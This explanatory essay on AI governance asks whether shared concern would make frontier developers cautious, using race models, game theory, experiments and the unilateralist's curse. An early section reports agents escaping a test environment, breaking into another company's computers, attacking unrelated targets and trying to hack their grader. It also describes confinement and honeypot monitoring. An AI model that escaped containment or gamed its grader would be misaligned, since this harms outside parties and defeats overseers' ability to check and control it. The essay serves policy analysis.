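# Would shared concern make AI developers cautious enough? Isolating systems and slowing development when a risk is recognised

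## What is the argument that shared concern would make developers careful?

AI governance is the study of how companies and governments should manage artificial intelligence (AI). One of its older questions is whether the companies that build the most capable systems would handle them carefully once they understood the danger. Shared concern means that all the leading developers accept that a particular danger is real and serious. Adequate caution means that they isolate, test and delay enough to bring the risk down to a level an informed outsider would accept. Some people expect shared concern to produce adequate caution more or less by itself. Others think that competition, or disagreement about how hard the problem is, will hinder it.

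### The companies and the danger

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they have competitors in China. Their engineers start with a huge set of random numbers and adjust them repeatedly until the model's output scores well. Because they do not write the model's behaviour line by line, it can surprise them.

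Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. In a public example from the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) got out of their test environment during a test of hacking skills and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. OpenAI later paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

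The damage was small, and people worry more about loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct a system or switch it off. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would have reason to take resources that people depend on, and that people might be no better placed to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with humans. The machine would not need to be malicious. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could bring such a machine sooner and leave less time to prepare.

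Isolation means keeping a system away from the internet, outside computers and ordinary users while its developers build and test it. The older literature calls this confinement or "boxing", and *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) collects the main techniques. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks.) Researchers can mix in questions with known answers to catch a system that lies. They can also set up "honeypots", tempting resources that the system must not touch, and watch whether it tries to use them. A completely isolated system would be useless because nobody could observe it, but any output that people read gives the system a way to influence them.

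Slowing down can mean a pause, which temporarily stops the training or use of more capable systems, or pacing, which limits how fast capabilities improve without stopping them. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto a car already doing 65 miles an hour. Most of the insiders who now want restraint want pacing. In July 2026, staff of rival companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to make pacing possible. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the many signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

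### The argument at its strongest

If one of a frontier developer's systems escapes control and does catastrophic harm, the people who run the developer die or face ruin with everyone else. They can't avoid the harm the way a factory owner who poisons a river can by living upstream.

Katja Grace (2022) pointed out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without a treaty or inspectors, because eating it is in almost nobody's interest and people know that. If advanced AI is bad enough for whoever builds it, good information might likewise be most of the coordination anybody needs. Grace allowed that irrational people and people with unusual values would still be a problem. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues similarly that a team that spends nothing on safety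 is competing to take over a world worth nothing, and would often do better with a smaller chance of winning something worth having.

The argument requires little of a developer considered alone. Let *L* be what its owners and staff would lose in a catastrophe, *d* the amount by which caution lowers the probability of one, and *c* the cost of that caution. Caution is worthwhile when *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose *L* is the whole present and future value of the company, and six months' delay costs 3 percent of it. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruin by more than three percentage points. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey that Grace cites put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. On that rough estimate, the delay would have to remove between 30 and 60 percent of the risk. That is a large reduction for six months, but the calculation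 counts only the company's value. Anyone who includes their own life and their children's lives in *L* will accept a far smaller reduction.

The benefit of a delay also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

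Shared concern can more easily lead to caution because there are few developers. Samuel Hammond, an economist who wants companies to agree on delays between each large step in capability, speaks of coordinating a "handful of key actors", in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. According to the website Stellar Moments, Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that without adversaries abroad, the competition would be between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said he was very confident the two could work it out, but the absence of adversaries abroad is a large condition.

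These companies also employ people who understand the danger and, unusually for an industry, warn about their own product. Some rate the danger far above the survey's median. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the July letter, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse at roughly 40 percent. By September 2026, heads of leading laboratories were saying publicly that development should slow.

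Grace suspects that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the start of the 1930s. If neglect could delay work on such a valuable discovery for eleven years, deliberately delaying AI development by one or two years does not look impossible.

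### Where the argument comes from

*Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2013) contains the first careful statement of the argument, though Muehlhauser did not believe it. He called it an "argument for hope" and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument is that if visible signals precede advanced AI, the people in charge will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids. Such signals will probably come, on this view, because performance in vision, speech and games mostly improves along smooth curves. Safety measures are therefore likely, and if people take them, things will go fine. Muehlhauser also listed a reason to expect more of leaders on AI than on climate change, which is that personal and tribal selfishness may favour reducing the risk from AI.

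He noted that the argument is not deductively valid as stated. Its weakest step is the last, from "some safety measures" to "enough safety measures". He doubted the argument because he thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that there was a more than 10 percent chance of no visible signals, and that the measures would probably be insufficient. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered his title question with "probably not".

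Muehlhauser had governments in mind as much as companies. That July, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) released the first version of their survey as a technical report, in which they also discussed developers' own beliefs. They generally favoured regulating AI research, but argued that rules might prove ineffective if developers privately thought the fears overblown and followed only the letter of the law. The much larger group of people working in the field might therefore need convincing, as well as governments.

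Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) mostly supports the pessimists, because it describes competing projects that sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. It also describes what very cautious developers would do, which is to join in one international project, perhaps almost completely isolated from the world, and build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Miles Brundage, whose comments are in *Superintelligence 28*, was more hopeful about ordinary companies. He wrote that the better firms might invest heavily in safety, out of self-interest as well as altruism, if many AI researchers really care about safety or customers reward ethical firms.

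Some researchers have made a more confident version of this argument. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Asya Bergal (2020) reported on conversations with five researchers who were relatively optimistic that people would develop advanced AI safely. One of them, Rohin Shah, put the chance of safety without extra intervention at 90 percent, largely because he expected AI to progress gradually and researchers to fix problems as they came up.

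The best-known version of the argument in 2026 is that of Dean Ball, a former White House staffer. He told Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". Ball argues that even a modest effort, made across the whole of advanced civilisation, applies more mindpower than all of humanity had until very recently. He signed the July letter, and has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

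Ball claims that modest measures would be enough and that people can manage them. Mowshowitz doubts both claims. He thinks companies and governments are not on track even for moderate prudence, which would put them in a strong position only if superintelligence turns out tamer than he expects. Otherwise, he writes, people would need at least an extraordinary effort. The two men agree that moderate prudence requires little sacrifice and is worth having. They disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about the character of developers.

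### What has to be true

Laid out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers notice the danger in time.
2. They agree on its size.
3. Each of them is willing to pay for caution.
4. Isolation and testing work.
5. Rivals take the same care, and each developer can see that they do.

By 2026 there have been many warning signs, so the doubt is now whether developers will recognise the danger in time. Sotala and Yampolskiy explained how a gradual start can mislead. Research can go at most twice as fast when machines do half of it, which feels manageable, but up to a hundred times as fast when they do 99% of it. Hammond adds that slow human work has so far left time between models for researchers to test new abilities and build defences, and fully automated research would remove that time.

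Agreement on the size of the danger matters because the size determines how long a delay is justified. Someone who accepts Thomas's 40 percent should be ready to give up years of progress, while someone who thinks the figure is 1 percent might reasonably give up a few months, though both would sincerely call the danger serious.

A shared danger does not automatically make people willing to slow down, because delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he counts the benefits humanity would miss as a harm of not building AI. Grace mentions people who expect AI to bring very long lives and do not want to die just before it does. The risk of everyone dying also deters people less if they expect to die soon anyway. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by the economist James Miller that such a person, if they cared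 mainly about surviving, could rationally set a dangerous system free for a small chance of rescue.

Sotala and Yampolskiy cautiously supported isolation as a first line of defence, especially for a team that unexpectedly builds something powerful and has spent little on security. They worried that a team using elementary confinement would believe it had done its duty. Most writers they reviewed expected outside constraints to gain time with weaker systems but to be useless against truly superintelligent ones. Confinement also makes a system less useful, so its owners always have a reason to loosen it.

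One company's care does not protect anyone from a rival's system, which is why leaders tend to attach conditions to their support for restraint. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported from Davos that Hassabis would back a pause if every company and country joined. The World Economic Forum's page about their session quotes Amodei as saying of the danger that "if we all work together we can address" it. Developers would need some way to check on one another before they could rely on one another, and Amodei has since proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

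Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the situation is now so dangerous that doing capabilities research at a frontier laboratory is irrational for anyone, whatever the other laboratories do. He adds that if one laboratory stopped, it would be easier for the rest to stop. Mowshowitz was not yet persuaded, though he was less sure than he had been two weeks before. Even if Irving is right about what a single company should do, the danger remains until the others stop too.

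The argument needs all five premises, so it fails if any one of them does. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 percent. The 80 percent figure is invented, and a frightening accident might make several of the premises more likely at once.

Critics raise two main objections. A developer that fully accepts the danger may still hurry, for fear that a less careful rival will get there first. Developers who agree that the danger is real may also disagree about how hard it is to avoid, so the most optimistic may take a step that the others refused.

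## If all developers agree about the danger, why might each still hurry?

A cautious developer loses part of its lead, and how much safety its caution adds depends on what its rivals do. Two developers can therefore agree exactly about a danger and both still hurry. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, helps to work out when this would happen.

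### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 1, where all the numbers are illustrative rather than estimates. Each can race or go slowly, which allows time for isolation and testing. If both choose the same pace, each expects half the prize. If only one races, it expects 0.9 and the other expects 0.1. Racing risks a catastrophe, which would leave both with 0, while going slowly together is safe. Both developers know exactly how dangerous racing is.

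Suppose a developer expects its rival to go slowly. Going slowly too is worth 0.5, while racing alone is worth 0.9 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a lone racer causes a catastrophe. Racing is therefore better whenever *p* is below about 44 percent. A developer could believe that racing carried a 40 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone and still gain, on average, by racing.

Scoring a catastrophe as 0 treats it as no worse than winning nothing, which favours racing. If a catastrophe scores −1 instead, racing alone is worth 0.9 × (1 − *p*) − *p*, and the limit falls to about 21 percent. The survey median that Grace cites, 5 to 10 percent, is still well below that. Someone who put the risk of racing at 10 percent would hold back only if a catastrophe scored below about −3.

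The rival may also race. The table shows what one developer can expect at two levels of danger, with catastrophe again valued at 0.

| What happens | Lower danger (20% if one races, 30% if both do) | Higher danger (50% if one races, 60% if both do) |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| It goes slowly while the rival races | 0.08 | 0.05 |

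At the lower level of danger, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and each expects 0.35, although both would prefer the 0.50 they could each get by going slowly together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At the higher danger, a developer does best by copying its rival. If the rival goes slowly, going slowly yields 0.50 and racing yields 0.45. If the rival races, racing yields 0.20 and going slowly yields 0.05. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable because neither developer gains by changing course alone, which makes this an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

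So recognising a large danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. That is progress, but which of the two stable outcomes the developers reach depends on trust. In the higher-danger column, a developer should go slowly only if it is at least 75 percent confident that its rival will too. If a catastrophe counts as −1, about 8 percent confidence is enough. Developers who agree on the probability of a disaster may need very different amounts of trust, depending on how much worse than losing they think a disaster would be.

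People in the industry usually describe their situation as the first game, the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the companies whose staff had just signed the July letter. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's report for the research organisation RAND is titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Samuel Hammond says the leading American companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China.

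*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, disputes the label. In its simplest model, the payoff is 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. Building it leads to doom, a loss of *D*, with probability *p*, and otherwise the winner gains *W*. If a rival holds back, building is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × *W* is greater than *p* × *D*. Once *p* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), a developer does better to hold back too, and the race becomes an assurance game. That threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times worse, and 1 percent if it is 99 times worse.

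People usually say developers race because they fear losing to the other side. The threshold does not depend on how terrible that loss would be, because a developer whose rival is holding back has nobody to lose to. The fear does affect trust, since a developer that dreads losing needs to be surer that its rival has stopped. The post acknowledges this and calls verification and assurance the hard part. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, similarly concludes that racing is not always the best strategy for states, and that under some conditions a moratorium on superintelligence would serve their own interests.

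Both descriptions assume that the developers would like everyone to slow down. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, strongly rejected that assumption when he spoke to Wiblin in July 2025. If he is right, some developers prefer a race to joint restraint, and assurance that others would slow down wouldn't change their minds. Game theorists call this situation deadlock. It can arise in the LessWrong model when doom is unlikely and the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing.

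Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) names five conditions that make restraint easier for developers who want it, and they fit the game closely. High trust means each developer is confident that the others will cooperate. Shared upside means joint restraint is worth a lot to everyone, and shared downside means a joint race would be bad for everyone. Low exposure means a cautious company loses little if its rival races, and low advantage means the rival gains little by racing.

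The last two can make a large difference. Suppose a lone racer could expect only 0.7 of the prize, leaving 0.3 for the slow developer. At the higher danger, with catastrophe valued at 0, the confidence a developer needs before it slows down falls from 75 percent to 25 percent. It falls because coming second is less bad, even though developers are no more trustworthy or worried than before.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

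In the best-known formal model of an AI race, developers choose how careful to be, rather than having only two options as in the game above. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

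A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity. A team with zero enmity therefore doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The danger then depends partly on whether teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The last case, public information, has a simple solution that a reader can check.

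Let the leader's capability exceed the second team's by Δ, and let the leader choose safety *s*. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). It therefore stays behind as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing, so it chooses Δ / *e*, or complete safety if Δ / *e* is above 1, which matches the paper's result.

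With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win only by dropping its safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to lower its safety to win. At the same enmity, the leader could be completely safe if its lead grew to 0.5, but would have to give up all safety if the teams were level.

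Every team in this model knows exactly how likely a disaster is at any given level of safety, and all agree that a disaster would be worth nothing to them. The unilateralist's curse, in which whoever most underestimates a risk takes the risky step, therefore doesn't arise. The danger comes from enmity between teams, close competition, and the speed a team gains by skimping on safety. If there were no enmity, every team would choose complete safety.

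Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, so differences in skill can matter twice as much as abandoning every precaution. Their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if both know both. A team that sees its rival is close in capability knows it must cut corners to stay ahead. With lower enmity and smaller differences in skill, the risk can be lower when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, but it is never higher when they know neither.

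More competitors usually add to the risk. With five ignorant teams instead of two, the same formulas give a 60 percent chance of disaster. The paper suggests merging projects and building trust, since friendlier teams would gain less from beating each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the same full-information case and considers whether developers could promise in advance to share enormous profits. Such a promise might work much like lower enmity, because a developer that expects a share of a rival's profits has less reason to take risks to beat that rival.

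In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot watch a rival and respond, or stop to learn more. The model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Later researchers have changed these simplifying assumptions, sometimes with quite different results.

### What later models change

In *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, the risk falls only on the team that acts unsafely, which should make caution easier than when everybody shares the disaster. Teams need a number of rounds to reach the goal. A safe team spends resources on safety in each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team spends nothing on safety and moves faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that outsiders discover an unsafe team's conduct and refuse its product.

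Exposure of that kind could be a strong deterrent. In the second model, teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, so a team that goes 50 percent faster than a safe rival gets 60 percent of it. If the only drawback of safety were lost speed, a one in six chance of getting caught and earning nothing would cancel the advantage. If safety also cost money, the chance would have to be higher. The deterrent is weaker when the worst consequences come after the race and fall on everyone, which is the case that worries people most.

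Developers who would all suffer in a catastrophe may still race if holding back alone wouldn't make it less likely. In the two-developer game, suppose that one racer is enough to create the whole danger and a second adds nothing to it. A developer that expects its rival to race then faces the same chance of catastrophe whatever it does. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect its choice, which is between half the prize if it races and a tenth if it doesn't. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

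*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a related trap among firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. This can be rational, because a firm that holds back would still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival. The paper also finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if any firm reaches AGI. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect from adding teams.

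Developers can also change their minds as a race goes on. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models a race in which waiting allows further learning. The 2026 calls for pacing prompted Fudenberg and Koh's own model, which is the most useful one for judging those calls.

In the model, two firms can each set their speed anywhere from a complete pause to full speed, and change it at any moment. Safety advances at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than a firm advances at full speed. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's.

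The assumption that safety work takes time regardless of how fast the firms go has some support. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability, so less safety work gets done before systems reach the next.

The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is when it starts from the limit of what is safe. Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. In an equilibrium, neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone. Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, pacing is an equilibrium and a race at every stage is not, because a leader would gain from slowing down for a while even against a rival that never stops. Between those values, both pacing and racing are equilibria. This middle range is (1 − *g*) × *β* wide, so it would disappear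 if a rival's progress did not hurt a firm.

In one example, the band runs from 0.5 to 1 and the hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level at the safety limit would each get 0.40 from pacing together and about 0.345 from racing, in units of their starting profits, so both should want to pace. But a firm with a small lead does very slightly better by racing at once, which gets it 0.3448, than by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, which gets it 0.3396.

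This strengthens the worked game's conclusion, because here the firms can react to each other and nobody has set the payoffs by hand. It also shows that if capability is already far beyond what is safe, the leader may prefer to race for ever, even against a rival that would have cooperated. Pausing doesn't immediately remove the danger from existing systems, and a long wait for safety to catch up sacrifices too much growth. Shared concern may therefore do less if it arrives late.

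Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when each firm can see a rival's new model only after a delay, as when companies keep their best systems for internal use. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone responds. If the hazard always stays below the top of the middle band, pacing lasts only when the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that seeing a rival's progress makes teams cut corners, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond. Visibility is more likely to help when developers are already showing some restraint and can respond if a rival abandons it.

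The firms in this model care only about their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society, according to the paper. But real races have more than two participants, and nobody can measure the gap between capability and safety as precisely as the equations specify it.

### How people behave in a race

Real people may be kinder or more impatient than the players in a model. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online, asked them to act as rival technology companies, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

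The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. Winners then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of their choices that were unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

People chose the unsafe option 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, 55.8 percent at 60 percent, and 56.4 percent at 90 percent. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they didn't. Both groups behaved more safely than the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. People's appetite for risk in a separate gamble didn't predict their choices.

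In one of the statistical models, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times higher when the rival had just chosen it. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker and barely reaches statistical significance, and only in the most detailed analysis. The researchers turned to both questions after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the associations as cause and effect.

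The rules also make high rates of unsafe play less surprising. Against a rival that was always safe, a single unsafe choice was enough to win a nine-round race, and it carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback even in the group with the highest maximum risk. No player's unsafe choices could cause a setback for anyone else. The experiment shows how readily people speed up in response to a fast rival when a small lead wins everything, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a danger they all shared.

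Shared danger is central to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and technology companies, usually American and Chinese, while AI grows more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours in total. At the end of a game, a team that had built the most advanced kind of AI rolled dice to find out whether it was safe, and a bad result could mean disaster for the whole world.

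No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many players already knew about the risks of AI. Players representing companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, and then often neglected it themselves. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or build the technology together, the facilitator sometimes asked each team in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources was not.

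These games are the most direct evidence here that people can voice concern and hurry anyway, but the evidence is weak. It comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games. A game with victory conditions and a final turn also encourages players to rush at the end, and they face no real consequences if they destroy its world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the best chances of a good ending came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and reaching agreements with strong verification, although even then the ending usually depended on a dice roll.

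### Can it be rational to stop alone?

Geoffrey Irving, who wants laboratories to stop even if their rivals don't, denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the case for stopping alone depends on how dangerous the situation is, and is neither obvious nor true by definition. He would prefer coordination across the industry, and laws and treaties even more, but doubts there is time to wait for them.

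He had sounded less certain in an earlier interview for 80,000 Hours, which Reed conducted on 29 June 2026, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Asked whether any one developer should slow down by itself, he answered, "I think that's hard." But he thought that agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could slow the whole field, and that one laboratory's stand might bring such an agreement much closer. He said heads of laboratories didn't want to hear this. He granted that their insistence on moving only together had some merit, but also found it very convenient for them.

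Part of Irving's position is that a developer should stop even if nobody follows. In the worked game, where a lone racer creates a 50 percent risk and catastrophe is valued at 0, that would be right only if a second racer pushed the risk above 90 percent. If catastrophe is valued at −1, the threshold falls to about 63 percent, and it falls further the worse a catastrophe is. Each developer therefore has to judge how much danger its own participation adds. The developer with the most powerful systems in the world may add a great deal, but a company some way behind could reasonably think that it adds very little.

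The danger may also come from developers who lose the race. The LessWrong post's author says in a comment that if a losing side's misaligned system could also cause doom, stopping is the best choice within a range of high risks, whatever the rival does. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes this possibility by assuming that only the first AI matters. Several developers' systems escaped control in 2026, which makes that assumption harder to defend.

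Irving's other claim, that one stop makes the next easier, rests on weaker assumptions. Suppose one developer visibly stops first and its rival then decides whether to follow. At the higher danger in the table, the rival gets 0.50 for stopping and 0.45 for racing alone, so it stops. The first developer doesn't need to trust anyone in advance, as long as its rival can see that it has really stopped and judges the danger the same way.

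By a rough estimate from Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5 percent of the value of racing at once, because it can start racing again when the rival draws level. If the rival slows down too, the same assumptions give the leader a value of about 0.370, compared with 0.3448 from racing. On those figures, slowing down is worth trying if the leader sees at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will do the same. A real company might find it harder to restart after losing staff, customers and investors, and would then need a higher chance of the rival slowing down.

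In the same model, a company that is behind has less reason to slow down. If it does, the leader has less reason to wait for it, because the wait would be longer. A stop is therefore most likely to spread if the leader starts it, though the leader has the most to give up. Axios also describes the fear that American companies would lose the lead in AI to China by slowing down on their own. In that case, the leader would have to persuade others besides its domestic rivals.

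So Irving is right that stopping alone can be rational, and that calling the race a prisoner's dilemma can hide this. His argument is strongest for a leader that can show it has stopped and can restart if nobody follows. It also depends on how dangerous the rival thinks racing is. In the worked game, a rival that put the risk of racing alone at 20 percent would carry on, because it would expect 0.72 from doing so and 0.50 from stopping.

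## What if developers disagree about how hard the problem is?

In most of the race models, every developer knows exactly how dangerous racing is, but real developers have to estimate it. A developer that thinks the risk is small may go ahead even if it trusts its rivals completely and doesn't mind losing to them.

### What "taking the risk seriously" can hide

Developers who all take the risk seriously can still disagree about how likely a disaster is, how soon dangerous systems will arrive, how hard it is to prevent misalignment, and what evidence would show that a system is safe.

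Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a numerical model of an AI race, uses a 75 percent chance if development goes ahead at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its lower figure is 25 percent, which another group, Samotsvety Forecasting, gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. In the model, a common rule on speed lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if the higher figure is right and by 21 points if the lower one is. A developer who believes the lower figure therefore has less than a third as much to gain from an agreement, although a 25 percent chance of catastrophe is still enormous.

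Disagreement about timing can matter just as much. Mowshowitz wrote in August 2026 that sincere disputes about AI policy usually stem from different expectations of how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. A developer who thinks dangerous systems are ten years away can accept that they would carry a 20 percent risk of disaster and still see no reason to delay this year's model. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected experts' forecasts and found that the vast majority predicted much slower progress than laboratory leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence implied. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The forecasts predate the rapid progress of 2026.

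Two senior people at Anthropic have emphasised different things about how hard alignment is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that, although nobody can reduce the risks to zero, "with the right choices, we can make them very small". *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that two months earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Both statements can be true, since a problem may be solvable before anyone has solved it, but Amodei's is a reason to continue carefully and Hubinger's could be a reason to wait.

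Experts also disagree about what would count as proof of safety. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, researchers asked national security professionals whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI system built for cyber operations. Forty-eight percent answered that it depended entirely on implementation, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 26 percent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that American and Chinese experts, if surveyed now about the risks and how to address them, would give many contradictory answers, with no clear majority. Developers could therefore all promise to wait until a system is safe and then resume at different times. For example, if a model passes every test, one developer may conclude that it is safe, while another suspects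 that it recognised that it was being tested.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several parties can take a risky step alone, the party that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to take it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that even when everyone wants only what is best for all, the group takes the step more often than it should if each person acts on their own judgement. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared this with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may well have overpaid, because everyone else valued the item less. The EA Forum's entry on the unilateralist's curse gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

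A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose using a new system carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, and no developer would knowingly accept more than 10 percent. Each developer estimates the risk independently. Their errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between 10 and 30 percent.

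A developer wrongly goes ahead if its estimate is more than 10 points too low, which happens 16 percent of the time. With five developers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 percent, so at least one goes ahead 58 percent of the time. With ten developers, this rises to 82 percent. This happens even though all of them have the same standards and are right about the risk on average.

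If the five developers act on the average of their estimates, many of their errors cancel out. The standard deviation of the average is only about 4.5 points, and the group wrongly goes ahead about 1 percent of the time.

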